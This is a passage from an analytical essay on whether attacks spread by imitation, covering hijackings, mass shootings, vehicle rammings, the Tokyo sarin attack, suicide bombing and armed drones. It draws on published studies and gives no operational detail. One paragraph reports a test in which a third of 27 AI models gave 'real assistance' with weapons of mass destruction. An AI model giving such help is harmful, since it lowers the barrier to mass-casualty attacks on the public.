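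Dugan and colleagues' findings on security are clearer. In early 1973, American airports installed metal detectors, the government stationed police at passenger checkpoints, and the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial. These measures came within weeks of each other, so the researchers could only estimate their combined effect. The hazard fell by about 80% for flights from American airports and by 63% for non-terrorist hijackings worldwide.

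The estimated fall in terrorist hijackings was 47%, but with only 123 cases it was not statistically significant. Dugan and colleagues therefore report that the measures reduced non-terrorist hijackings but not terrorist ones. They acknowledge, however, that the difference between the two estimates is weak evidence that terrorists responded differently and could easily be due to chance.

There is still good reason to think that terrorists might learn different lessons from an attack. The hijackings of 11 September 2001 were failures by the official definition. But a group that wants publicity may be encouraged by an attack in which all the hijackers died, so a model that counts only escapes as successes could miss the attack that the group was copying.

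### Would the wave have ended anyway?

American hijackings almost stopped after airports began to screen every passenger. Landes counted 124 between 1968 and 1972, then one in 1973 and ten more by the autumn of 1976. Using the pattern up to 1972, he estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings, on top of those 11, if airports had not introduced the screening and the chance of catching a hijacker had stayed at its 1972 level.

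This estimate assumes that would-be hijackers would have kept responding to risk as they had before 1973. Hijacking may instead have been a fad that was already fading. Landes tested this possibility by using the number of hijackings in other countries to measure the fad's strength. Halving foreign hijackings in 1968 to 1972 would have reduced American ones by 15 to 19%, while catching 80% of hijackers instead of 45% would have reduced them by 55 to 63%.

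Landes concluded that deterrence mattered more than fashion. However, the test would miss a purely American fad, and Holden's results suggest that American hijackers paid little attention to what happened abroad. The parachute hijackings also seem to have ended before universal screening began. Landes thought that the many failures and long prison sentences had deterred people by the end of 1972, and a change to the aircraft's rear doors had made jumping harder.

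If people copy successes, a measure that makes attempts fail also prevents the later attempts those successes would have inspired. Dugan and colleagues estimate that the chance of success for a typical hijacking from an American airport fell from 0.30 to 0.05 after the 1973 measures. If each success inspired two further attempts, R, the average number of further attempts each attempt inspires, would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.1. Each spontaneous attempt would then have led to about 1.1 attempts in total, including itself, instead of 2.5.

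Other waves of violence may be harder to stop. In *Dynamics of terrorism*, Hamilton and Hamilton (1983) fitted contagion models to international terrorism in 16 countries between 1968 and 1978. They found some evidence that one act was less likely to incite others in poorer and less democratic societies, and suggested that repression might be easier there.

### The dispute over mass shootings

Researchers disagree about whether one mass shooting makes another more likely in the following days or weeks. In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (2015), Sherry Towers and colleagues fitted a self-exciting model to American data and found that the risk stayed higher for about two weeks after an attack. Two other groups analysed the same data and found no contagion. Towers replied that they missed it because they grouped the events into time intervals, which loses information about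 the exact gaps between them.

Counting shootings by calendar week can hide how close together they were, because a shooting on Sunday and another the next day fall in different weeks. But an effect that appears with one method and disappears with another is probably not large. Later work has not settled the matter. One study of public mass shootings found that media coverage had no effect on how many followed in the short term, and another found at most a subtle effect.

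Diouane and Silver (2026), in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, used a pair of linked Hawkes processes to examine whether one attacker's fate influenced the next attacker's. They studied 200 shootings between 1966 and 2024, of which 128 ended with the attacker's death at the scene and 72 did not. The numbers below are the average number of further shootings of each kind that one shooting directly sets off, with 95% intervals in brackets.

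| Earlier shooting | Next attacker dies at the scene | Next attacker survives |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker survives | 0.34 (0.09 to 0.81) | 0.04 (0.004 to 0.10) |
| Attacker dies at the scene | 0.14 (0.01 to 0.53) | 0.02 (0.0007 to 0.07) |

Weighted by the number of shootings of each kind, these estimates give an overall R of about 0.24. But the intervals are so wide that the data are compatible with almost no contagion or with a great deal. Shootings occurred only once every 106 days on average, so a few that happened to fall close together can change the result a lot.

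An interval that starts just above zero is also poor evidence that contagion exists, because Diouane and Silver's model allows only values between 0 and 1. Its intervals can come very close to zero but can never include it.

The strongest effect across all 58 years was that a shooting whose attacker survived raised the risk, for around 20 days, of one in which the attacker died. When the researchers analysed the years from 2000 onwards separately, this effect was smaller, at 0.25, and lasted about four days. Their model assumes a constant background rate, and they acknowledge that it is a poor fit over the full period for shootings in which the attacker died, which suggests that something else had changed.

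Diouane and Silver suggest that attackers who survive stay in the news longer because of their arrests and trials, and that imitators may want the fame without the trial. They do not claim to have shown that shootings themselves are contagious, because an attack usually takes a lot of planning and requires weapons, while the decision to die can take seconds. An attack that takes less preparation, such as driving a vehicle into a crowd, could come sooner after the attack it imitates.

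Studies of individual attackers suggest much longer delays. Diouane and Silver cite Lankford and Silva (2024), who identified copycats from the attackers' own statements and from similarities with their role models. Nearly 80% of them acted more than a year after their role model, and the average gap was about eight years. A timing study that looks for a rise within two weeks would miss nearly all of these. So people can copy mass shootings without producing visible clusters, and failing to find short-term contagion is weak evidence about how many copycats there are.

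### Why clustering alone does not prove contagion

Attacks can also cluster when nobody is copying anyone. Suppose that half of all months are quiet, averaging one attack, and half are busy, averaging five, because a new tool or a security gap temporarily makes attacks easier. If attacks within each month happen independently of one another, the monthly count has a mean of 3 and a variance of 7.

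In a Hawkes process, each attack directly triggers R others on average. If that effect fades well within a month, the variance of monthly attack counts is about 1/(1 − R)² times the mean. If no attacks were copies but changes in the background rate made the variance about 2.4 times the mean, a researcher who assumed a constant background rate would estimate R at about 0.35 and wrongly conclude that roughly a third of the attacks were copies. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI-run attacks if better models came out every few months, because each release could change the background rate.

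A common cause could also explain Holden's finding that hijacking attempts followed successes but not failures. Weak security makes hijackings more likely to succeed and may also encourage people to try. Attempts would then increase after a run of successes even if none of the later hijackers had heard of the earlier ones. In the late 1960s, American airlines did not resist hijackers who wanted to go to Cuba, and Cuba had not yet made hijacking a crime. Dugan and colleagues warn that a factor they did not measure could have caused some of the clustering they found.

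Researchers can reduce the problem by letting the background rate vary over time. Porter and White allowed for seasons and long-term trends in terrorist attacks in Indonesia from 1994 to 2000, and the attacks were still more clustered than expected by chance. This rules out slow or seasonal changes as the explanation, but not a sudden change that affects many attackers at once.

Clustering in time also does not show that different people were involved. The Indonesian data include one day with 36 attacks, which looks more like coordination than imitation. Porter and White therefore modelled the days on which attacks happened separately from the number of attacks on each day. But daily attacks by a single group over a week would still look contagious.

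Newspapers may give more space to groups that are already growing more dangerous, so a correlation between coverage and later attacks would be weak evidence that coverage causes attacks. A better test needs something that changes how many people hear about an attack without changing how easy it is to carry out. In *The Effect of Media Attention on Terrorism* (2017), the economist Michael Jetter used natural disasters, which can push an attack out of the news for reasons unrelated to the terrorists. He compared New York Times coverage with later attacks in the same countries and found that more coverage led to more attacks.

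The method works only if disasters affect terrorism through the news alone, and not, for instance, by keeping security forces busy. It also doesn't show whether the coverage inspired new attackers or encouraged the original group to strike again. The parachute hijackings are better evidence of new attackers, because the later hijackers were different people who used the same unusual technique soon after Cooper made it famous.

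## Vehicle attacks that spread and nerve-gas attacks that mostly did not

Driving into a crowd takes only a vehicle, while making nerve gas takes chemists, equipment and money. If such requirements limit copying, a successful vehicle attack should attract far more imitators than a successful nerve-gas attack.

### The rise of vehicle attacks

People deliberately drove into crowds long before the method became common. CTC Sentinel's *Into the Crowd*, by Alexandre Rodde and Justin Olmstead (2025), mentions a woman who killed eight people in Prague with a truck in 1973. In the deadliest attack, on 14 July 2016, a supporter of the jihadist group Islamic State drove a truck through a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people.

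*'I did my bit'* (Miller and Hayward, 2019) traces how vehicle attacks spread, using 125 attacks from 1999 to 2017. The main source was the Global Terrorism Database, with cases added from another terrorism database and news reports. An attack counted if the driver meant to hit people and the vehicle was the main weapon, whether or not the driver had a political aim. Car bombs, kidnappings, car chases and attacks on buildings were left out.

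Until 2014, vehicle attacks were scattered and rare. They then multiplied in Israel and the West Bank, where ramming became the second most common form of attack during a wave of violence in 2015. Most of the attackers there acted alone. Miller and Hayward cite a study of 62 such rammings between 2000 and early 2016, which found that only 14.5% of the attackers had taken part in terrorism before. Some attackers seem to have had personal motives, such as debt or a forced marriage.

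The rise in Europe and North America came later. In 2017 there were 32 attacks in Western cities and ten in Jerusalem and the West Bank. Palestinians carried out ten of the 42, and jihadists carried out another ten. Four were revenge attacks on Muslims, four targeted left-wing protesters and five followed a quarrel. In the other nine, the driver had no clear motive, had mental health problems or wanted to die.

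Miller and Hayward argue that vehicle attackers had so little else in common that they must have copied the method from each other. They draw on Gabriel Tarde, a nineteenth-century French sociologist who thought imitation was the basic process of social life.

A few cases strongly support the idea that one vehicle attack can prompt another. In December 2014 a driver in Dijon injured 11 people, and within a day another man drove a van into a Christmas market in Nantes and injured 10. The authorities believed that he had no political or religious motive and had copied the Dijon attack. In June 2017 Darren Osborne drove a van at Muslims outside a London mosque, in revenge for a van and knife attack on London Bridge 16 days earlier. Four days later, another man allegedly drove a van at the owner of a London curry house while shouting that he was going to kill a Muslim.

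These cases meet several of the criteria for a copycat crime that *When severe violence becomes a script* takes from Surette's work. The later attack resembled the earlier one, and the attacker or someone else named the earlier one as the reason. But the article also points out that evidence that one offender influenced another does not show that the overall rate of attacks went up.

### Other explanations for the rise

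Journalists often blamed propaganda magazines for vehicle attacks. Al-Qaeda's *Inspire* encouraged such attacks in 2010, and Islamic State's *Rumiyah* did so in November 2016 and May 2017. Miller and Hayward object that the first prominent attacks in Western cities came more than four years after the *Inspire* article, and that the article may itself have been inspired by a 2006 attack at an American university. They also cite an estimate that fewer than 1,000 British internet addresses had downloaded the article.

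*Rumiyah* clearly did not start the rise, since both of its articles appeared after the Nice attack, though a burst of attacks did follow the first article. *Inspire* is harder to rule out. Copycat mass shooters acted about eight years after their role models on average, so the *Inspire* article could have influenced attacks four years later. People could also have learned of it from the news without downloading it.

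Appeals from leaders seem to have had little effect on their own. In September 2014, Islamic State's spokesman told supporters in the West to run people over if they had no better weapon. One supporter killed a Canadian soldier that way a month later, but Rodde and Olmstead found no other terrorist ramming in the West until January 2016. They counted seven in 2017, the most in any year, after the attacks in Nice and in Berlin, where a truck killed 12 people in December 2016. They conclude that deadly examples predict further attacks better than leaders' appeals do. That is plausible, but they list only 18 attacks from 2014 to March 2025.

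Other accounts of the period also rely on small numbers of attacks. The Counter Extremism Project's *Vehicles as Weapons of Terror* (2026) describes a wave of attacks in the autumn of 2016 that the Nice attack "set off" and that killed 12 people and wounded 67. Those totals match just three attacks, in Ohio, Vienna and Berlin, and all the deaths were in Berlin.

Better security elsewhere could have pushed terrorists towards easier targets. Miller and Hayward see some merit in this but point out that governments had been protecting airports and city centres for decades, so better security does not easily explain why vehicle attacks spread when they did.

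Cars and trucks were nothing new, so the common cause cannot have been a better tool, but it could have been a sudden increase in the number of people who wanted to attack. According to *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades*, terrorist attacks with knives and similar weapons averaged 38 a year worldwide from 1998 to 2013 and 163 a year from 2014 to 2020. They peaked in 2015, before the Nice attack. Islamic State's campaign and the violence in Israel and the West Bank would have increased both knife and vehicle attacks. Terrorist rammings in the West also fell from 2018, as Islamic State declined. If deadly attacks were enough to inspire more, those of 2017 should have kept the number of rammings up.

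But Islamic State cannot account for most of the drivers. *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) records 324 attacks worldwide since 1964. In the group of mostly rich countries it covers in most detail, which excludes Israel, 77% of attackers had unknown motives or were possibly mentally disturbed. Since 2013, ideological attacks in those countries have shown no upward trend, while other attacks have increased slightly.

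Part of the increase in non-political attacks may come from how researchers found them. The Global Terrorism Database covered only terrorism and did not yet include 2017, so Miller and Hayward had to find that year's attacks, a third of their total, in other sources. By then vehicle attacks were big news, and reporters may have covered incidents they would once have ignored. There were probably many such incidents, because TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Hostile Vehicle Attacks*, an analysis of nearly 800 cases, concludes that the main motive is everyday crime, such as domestic violence, rather than terrorism.

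Imitation therefore probably explains the choice of vehicles better than the number of attackers. Many people had a reason to attack at about the same time, and the news from Nice and Berlin gave them a method. People already knew that a truck could kill, but the two attacks changed how many deaths an attacker might expect and whether people thought of the method at all. Of the 189 people killed by terrorists in the West in 2016, 99 died in vehicle attacks, nearly all of them in Nice and Berlin.

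Although the barrier to vehicle attacks is so low, they did not multiply as hijackings had around 1970. Jenkins and Butterworth found clusters of attacks but no dramatic or sustained rise. They recorded 27 attacks in the nine months to July 2025, compared with about 15 expected from their figures for the previous twelve years. They see such clusters as evidence of contagion, but they report no statistical test, and they chose those nine months because there had been so many attacks.

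Comparing hijackings with vehicle attacks suggests that danger deters imitators. No hijacker died in the hijackings of 1968 and 1969, whereas about 27% of vehicle attackers have died. That risk may deter drivers who hope to survive, but it would not deter those who want to die.

### Sarin in the Tokyo subway

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people by early counts and 13 by later ones. Hospitals saw 3,227 people and admitted 493, according to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024). The cult had already killed people with sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994. Police had strong evidence against the cult within months of that attack but did not confront it, largely because Japanese law protected registered religious groups.

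Many analysts thought that Aum had broken a taboo and that more and deadlier attacks would follow. They expected later groups to overcome the technical problems that had limited the deaths. Chevrier, in *The Aftermath of Aum Shinrikyo* (1996), pointed out that the same facts could support the opposite conclusion. Aum had over a billion dollars in assets and could recruit scientists and buy sophisticated equipment, yet it had not killed large numbers of people. It may have wanted only to shock, or the technical obstacles may have been too great even for Aum, in which case a poorer group could expect to do worse.

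Chevrier added that there might be many failures that nobody had heard of, whereas an attack with mass casualties could not stay hidden. A careful imitator would therefore have rated the chance of success even lower than the public record suggested. Fairly simple explosives were also an easier way to get attention, as the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City had shown a month after the Tokyo attack.

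Chevrier was replying to Jonathan Tucker, a weapons specialist who had called chemical and biological terrorism an emerging threat but thought another large attack unlikely. Leonard Cole, a political scientist who commented alongside Chevrier, found this combination somewhat incongruous, but Tucker's forecast turned out to be fairly good.

### What followed the Tokyo attack

Aum had imitators in Japan. Tucker's *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (1999) analysed 415 incidents in which criminals or terrorists had sought or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Incidents peaked in 1995, mainly because of Aum and what Tucker calls "related copycat attacks in Japan". Tucker gives no details of these attacks, and none of them started a series of attacks on Aum's scale.

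The longer record comes from a database called POICN. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced it with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. According to the National Academies, it covers plots, attempts to get hold of materials, and possession, as well as actual attacks. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) has an updated version with 593 events up to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. The extra events include older cases that researchers had missed.

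The number of events has generally fallen since about 2000, whereas we would expect it to have kept growing if the Tokyo attack had inspired groups around the world. Binder traces each of the main surges in attacks to a single group or its successor: Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, from 2014 to 2017. Another peak, in 1998, consists mostly of 22 events that the Chinese government blamed on one group. These weapons are known to have killed 546 people in 35 years, about six times as many as one driver killed in Nice in a few minutes.

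The two Iraqi groups used chemical weapons repeatedly after Aum's attack, and at least 43% of the attacks in the database took place amid an insurgency. But Peter Bergen's history of these weapons in CTC Sentinel (2026) describes crude efforts. A former CIA officer who had worked to counter al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine bombs told Bergen that the explosions, not the chlorine, killed people. Islamic State made mustard gas only at low concentrations, even while it was taxing a population larger than New York City's. Neither Binder nor Bergen links either group's efforts to Aum's example.

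The number of plots that never became attacks followed a different course, rising fairly steadily from 1990 to 2005 and then dropping sharply. This is roughly what we would expect if publicity persuaded people to try something they could not do. It could equally reflect police work, since Binder found that these numbers tended to rise and fall with enforcement. In 32 cases the plotters gave up voluntarily, and in 12 of those they went on to plan an attack with conventional weapons.

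### The anthrax hoaxes of 1998

Biological weapons were even harder to use. Aum failed in all ten of its attempts to spread anthrax or botulinum toxin over cities. Tucker found only one terrorist attack with a biological agent between 1960 and 1999 that harmed anyone. In that attack, in 1984, a cult in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning, and none of them died.

But anyone could pretend to have a biological weapon. On 18 February 1998, police arrested Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with links to white-supremacist groups, who had allegedly threatened to release "military-grade anthrax" in Las Vegas. His anthrax turned out to be a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The arrest still got sensational coverage, and a wave of anthrax hoaxes followed across the United States. Tucker concluded that the coverage had made anthrax popular with potential offenders.

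The news about Harris showed that a threat to carry out an anthrax attack could alarm a city and make national headlines. That was all the hoaxers needed, even though Harris had not shown that such an attack could work. An attention hazard would produce this pattern, in which a failure attracts imitators because of its coverage. Chemical hoaxes had similarly peaked earlier, in 1986, after a second series of poisonings involving the painkiller Tylenol.

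The size of the effect is uncertain. The FBI used to investigate about a dozen cases a year involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. It opened 74 investigations in 1997 and 181 in 1998, and about 80% of the cases were hoaxes. The increase to 74 came before Harris's arrest, so it must have had another cause. Some of the later increase may also have come from people who saw the news and reported things they would once have ignored.

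In 1999 Tucker predicted more hoaxes and small attacks. Two years later, letters containing real anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a government biological weapons researcher who already had the skills and materials that the hoaxers lacked.

### How far difficulty explains the difference

Someone who saw the news from Tokyo could have concluded that sarin worked and still not thought an attack worth trying, because few people could make and use it competently. An attacker inspired by Nice didn't face that obstacle, because almost any adult can drive.

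People who could not copy the hard part of an attack sometimes did something easier instead. The anthrax hoaxers copied the threat, and some plotters who gave up on chemical or biological weapons turned to bombs. Counting only close repeats of the Tokyo attack will therefore miss most of the imitation, but counting every related incident will make it look far more dangerous than it was.

The two methods differed in more than difficulty. Groups may have avoided nerve gas because they feared a violent response from governments or the loss of recruits, as Chevrier suggested at the time. This explanation fits the jihadist groups poorly. A Saudi cleric approved the use of such weapons against American civilians on religious grounds in 2003, and Islamic State was willing to use them but could make only weak ones. Those groups seem to have been limited more by capacity than by willingness. It is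 harder to tell what held other groups back.

Two cases, especially two extremes, also cannot show how quickly imitation falls as attacks get harder. Most methods, including hacking with an AI agent, are harder than driving a truck and easier than making sarin. The two attacks also happened about twenty years apart, when news spread through different media, so the Nice attack might have had fewer imitators if it had happened in 1995.

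Technical barriers can also fall over time. Tucker warned in 1999 that the obstacles to mass-casualty terrorism were eroding, and Bergen now asks whether AI will lower them. Bergen cites a test of 27 AI models by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, in which a third gave "real assistance" with making weapons of mass destruction or planning an attack with them. Such help would not replace the tacit knowledge gained through laboratory practice. But POICN contains 309 events that never became attacks, so some people have wanted these weapons and failed to use them. If the barrier fell, people like them could act without any new example to copy. The resulting rise in attacks would appear to have a common cause, even if some of the attackers had first got the idea from Aum.

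## Which groups and states took up suicide bombing and armed drones

Suicide bombings and armed drone attacks are harder to carry out than truck attacks but easier than nerve gas attacks. A suicide bomb costs little, but a group needs members willing to die. Small drones that can drop explosives were beyond most armed groups until about 2013 and are now cheap. Hundreds of groups and states could have taken up one or the other, which gives researchers enough cases to compare.

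An adoption study compares the groups or states that took up a weapon with those that could have but didn't, to find what distinguishes the adopters. Suppose nine in ten groups that used suicide bombing had ties to an earlier user. That would be strong evidence that ties matter if only one in ten other groups had them, but no evidence if nine in ten did. In the most informative studies, researchers follow each group year by year to see what raised its chance of adopting the weapon the following year.

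### Suicide bombing

The Lebanese group Hezbollah carried out its first suicide attack in November 1982, and its bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut in October 1983 made the method famous. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) cites an estimate that a bomb cost about $150, so almost any group could afford one. The difficulty was organisational, because groups had to recruit and train people for an attack they would not survive, and accept losing them.

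Horowitz began with 823 terrorist groups recorded between 1968 and 2006. He kept the 233 that had attacked more than once and killed at least one person, because many of the others barely existed. Forty-one of the 233, or about 18%, had used suicide bombing. He then used logistic regression to estimate how much each characteristic changes the odds of adoption when the others stay the same.

A strong link to al-Qaeda multiplied a group's odds of adopting by about 6.5, according to his coefficients. This would raise a 10% chance to 42%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 29.

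Religious groups were also much more likely to adopt suicide bombing, especially if they were new. Horowitz estimated that a religious group under five years old had a 50 to 60% chance of adopting it, falling to 27% at fifteen years and 15% at twenty-two. The chance for non-religious groups was never much above 8%. Sixty-nine of the 75 religious groups were Islamic and none of the other six adopted it, so the data cannot show whether religion in general made the difference.

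Horowitz explains the effect of age by comparing old terrorist groups to established companies, which often struggle with inventions that make their existing skills less useful. An old group has bomb-makers and commanders whose standing depends on the old methods. The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque group ETA never took up suicide bombing. The IRA's criteria for a good operation included the safety of its members. The closest it came was forcing people to drive car bombs by threatening their families.

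Other researchers think the IRA avoided suicide bombing because it feared losing public support if it killed civilians. Horowitz replies that the IRA could have attacked soldiers and other well-defended targets, as the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka mostly did. The Tigers were not a religious group, yet they carried out 191 suicide attacks between 1981 and 2003, almost as many as all Middle Eastern groups combined. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia reportedly tried to adopt suicide bombing and failed, which is more direct evidence than the IRA's reluctance that some groups lack the capacity to adopt it.

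Horowitz's result for age has a serious weakness. He measured every group's age as of 2006, rather than when it was deciding whether to adopt suicide bombing, so a group that formed in 1985 and broke up in 1990 would count as 21 years old. His variable therefore measures when a group formed. Groups that formed later did so when suicide bombing was already common, and they may have adopted it for that reason rather than because they were flexible.

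Horowitz responds that even the early adopters were mostly young when they started, but this comparison leaves out groups that did not adopt the tactic. If most terrorist groups do not last long, most adopters will be young whatever their reasons for adopting it. Gilli and Gilli reanalysed the case in *The spread of military innovations* and found that it did not support Horowitz's theory once they had corrected problems in his research design. They put more weight on a group's need to overcome an enemy with better technology. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, they also argued that a group's size was a better measure of flexibility than its age.

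### What ties between groups passed on

The evidence on ties does not depend on how Horowitz measured age, and some of it comes from the histories of particular groups. In the mid-1990s Osama bin Laden sent al-Qaeda commanders and operatives to learn from Hezbollah, and reportedly told them to study the 1983 barracks bombing. Al-Qaeda already had money, weapons and committed members, so Horowitz infers that it went to Hezbollah for tacit knowledge. In 1998 al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa.

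But bin Laden had apparently decided on a major attack before he sent anyone, so the tie may have helped al-Qaeda carry out the attack without giving it the idea. Horowitz accepts that groups may look for a teacher after they have decided to adopt a tactic, but he answers that they would not need one if there were nothing to learn.

The case of Hamas is more informative because Israel, not Hamas, brought about its contact with Hezbollah. In 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians, most of them members of Hamas, to Lebanon. The deportees apparently trained with Hezbollah there, and Hamas began suicide bombings in 1993. Horowitz warns that first-hand evidence of what happened between the two groups is lacking. Reports of the Tamil Tigers' suicide vest also inspired Hamas to use something similar, although the two groups never met.

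*Twenty-first Century Diffusion Patterns*, a dissertation on how armed groups copy military innovations, also found that suicide bombing spread between groups that shared a social network from 1981 to 2000. Horowitz's diagram of the main adopters connects nearly all of them to an earlier one. But some of the connections are weak. Members of the Tamil Tigers, for example, trained with Middle Eastern and North African groups in the late 1970s and early 1980s, at least partly before Hezbollah's first suicide attack.

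Horowitz statistically tested only ties to al-Qaeda, and his data contain one entry per group, so they do not show whether a group's tie came before its first suicide bombing. Al-Qaeda may have chosen to work with groups that already used suicide bombing or wanted to. By his dates, 13 groups adopted it in the twenty years to 2001, and 27 between 2002 and the middle of 2006. The later surge followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, the most heavily publicised suicide attacks in history, but it also coincided with the war in Iraq and the growth of al-Qaeda's network, so publicity is one of several possible causes.

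### How states acquired drones

The United States began using armed drones in 2001, when it had "a virtual monopoly" on drones of any kind, according to Bergen and Rowland's *World of Drones* (2014). By December 2013, 82 countries owned drones, but few had armed ones. *Dawn of the Drones* (2015), by the American think-tank CNAS, reported that 87 countries owned drones. Ten of them had armed drones, and at least twenty more countries were developing armed drones.

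Armed drones continued to spread slowly. About two decades after the first American drone strikes, eighteen countries had them, fewer than one in ten of the world's states, according to Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (2022). Pickrell (2019) reported in Business Insider that the number of countries with military drones of any kind had risen from about 60 in 2010 to 95 in 2019.

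In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) used the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones to study which countries wanted them and which could get them. Countries facing terrorism or territorial disputes were more likely to seek drones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drones than governments that mixed features of the two. A country's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it got the most sophisticated drones.

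R&D World, citing other work by the same researchers, reported that 27 countries had advanced drones at the end of 2014, about a third of the countries that owned any drone. These drones weighed at least 1,320 pounds at take-off, and could fly at 16,000 feet and stay up for at least 20 hours. Everyone had been able to see what the American drones could do, so that knowledge alone cannot explain why only some countries had advanced drones.

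Countries that lacked the technology to build armed drones could buy them from foreign suppliers. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, tracked the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019 and found that China's entry into the export market changed which countries acquired them after 2011. American drone strikes had by then been public knowledge for about ten years, so a change in who was willing to sell explains the timing better than a change in what governments believed about the weapon.

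### How armed groups acquired drones

Hezbollah launched three armed drones at Israel in 2006, in the earliest recorded attack of this kind by an armed group. Israeli fighter jets shot down all three. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) lists the next attack in 2014, also by Hezbollah. The gap fits the finding from American hijackings that failures do not inspire imitators, but there was also little equipment that other groups could have bought to copy the attack.

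Drone use began spreading to more militant groups around 2013. Chávez and Swed write in *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones* that early adoption was limited to groups with more capacity, until rapid improvements in commercial drones opened it to many kinds of militants. Earlier hobby drones were crude and had to stay within the operator's sight. Newer ones could navigate by satellite, and CNAS noted that some of their abilities had once belonged only to major military powers.

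Islamic State was the first to show what an armed group could do with large numbers of such drones, using modified commercial models around the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Chávez and Swed (2020) put their cost at a few hundred dollars each. Braun's *Miniature Menace* quotes an American general's account of 70 drones appearing within 24 hours in early 2017 and almost halting the Iraqi offensive. At one point, by his account, twelve were directly overhead and the troops had only small arms to shoot at them.

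*Taking Fourth-Generation Warfare to the Skies?* (Haugstvedt and Jacobsen, 2020) collected 440 cases of armed drone use from news reports and databases. Armed groups mostly attacked well-defended targets and had not caused mass casualties. Haugstvedt's update covers 1,122 attacks from 2006 to 2023. Attacks first peaked in 2017, almost entirely because of Islamic State's defence of Mosul and Raqqa, and reached a higher peak in 2023.

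These totals reflect a few wars more than the number of groups that had adopted drones. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, carried out 431 of the attacks and Islamic State 257, together about 61%. Groups with ties to Iran, including the Houthis, accounted for 53.9%. Vision of Humanity's *How Drones Have Shaped the Nature of Conflict* counts groups instead of attacks, which is a better measure of adoption. The number of groups that had carried out at least one drone attack rose from six to 91 between 2018 and 2023. Reporters and researchers were probably paying more attention to drones by 2023, so the true increase may have been smaller.

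Adoption continued even as defenders got better at stopping the drones. Defenders intercepted 21% of attacks in the 2020 data and 37.3% in the longer record. If Haugstvedt made few changes to the older cases, defenders must have intercepted nearly half of the newer attacks. A high failure rate need not deter a group that loses only a cheap drone, and no pilot, when an attack fails.

*The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, by Chávez and Swed, is the closest equivalent to Horowitz's study of suicide bombing. It compares 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019, including those that never used drones. It counts drone programmes for propaganda and surveillance as well as attacks, so its results are not only about armed drones. A group's affiliations with other groups were the strongest predictor of adoption. Groups were also more likely to adopt drones if they had Iranian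 sponsorship, were involved in the drug trade or had a record of more intensive attacks.

### Ukraine, the cartels and other later adopters

From 2022, the world saw armed drones used on a much larger scale in the war in Ukraine, where soldiers on both sides dropped grenades from small commercial drones or flew the drones into the enemy. Haugstvedt thinks such displays are likely to influence groups that do not yet use armed drones.

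Researchers had documented armed drones belonging to Mexico's Jalisco New Generation Cartel by October 2020, sixteen months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Mexican cartels therefore did not get the idea from that war, though it may have changed how they use drones. GNET's *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026) presents them as adapting lessons from Ukraine.

A Towson University study, reported by Zócalo's *Narcodrones* in December 2026, counted about 220 incidents involving criminal groups' drones in Mexico between 2021 and 2025. The Jalisco cartel was responsible for the most, and Nueva Familia Michoacana for 12.6%. Haugstvedt recorded only 22 attacks in Mexico up to the end of 2023, but he required a verifiable date, place and target and noted that official totals were much higher, so the two counts do not show a tenfold increase.

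News reports from 2026 suggest that Mexican cartels are using armed drones more. Associated Press' *Mexican drug cartels are increasingly using bomb-laden drones and improvised explosive devices* (2026) describes the trend as the Jalisco and Sinaloa cartels fight over the state of Zacatecas. Horrell (2026), in *Cheap Drones Are A Costly Problem For Governments in Latin America*, includes Colombia and Brazil among the other countries trying to deal with criminals' drones. Amaya (2026), in *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America*, describes footage of a bomb falling towards security forces during a raid by some 2,500 police officers and soldiers.

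*The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) reports that the Chin National Army in Myanmar has a specialist unit that adds protection against jamming to commercial drones. The Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham went further and set up its own production, with 3D-printed parts, which another group could not copy with only the money to buy one drone. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's drones played an important role in the overthrow of the Assad government in December 2024.

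### The lag from demonstration to adoption

The delay between demonstration and imitation varied greatly. The table measures it from the 1983 Beirut barracks bombing for suicide bombing and from the first American armed drones in 2001 for drones.

| Adopter | Method | Approximate lag | What happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamas, 1993 | Suicide bombing | 10 years | Members trained with Hezbollah |
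| Al-Qaeda, 1998 | Suicide bombing | 15 years | Members studied with Hezbollah |
| Fatah, early 2000s | Suicide bombing | Almost 20 years | A new uprising began, with rival groups already using the method |
| Islamic State, 2016 | Armed commercial drones | 15 years | Commercial drones became cheap and capable |
| Jalisco cartel, by 2020 | Armed commercial drones | 19 years | Islamic State had used such drones about four years earlier |

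These lags can overstate how slowly a group acted. Hamas, for instance, formed only in 1988, halfway through its ten-year lag. Fatah, the main faction of the Palestine Liberation Organization, existed throughout, so its lag is better evidence of reluctance or difficulty. FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008) compares such groups to successful businesses stuck in their old routines.

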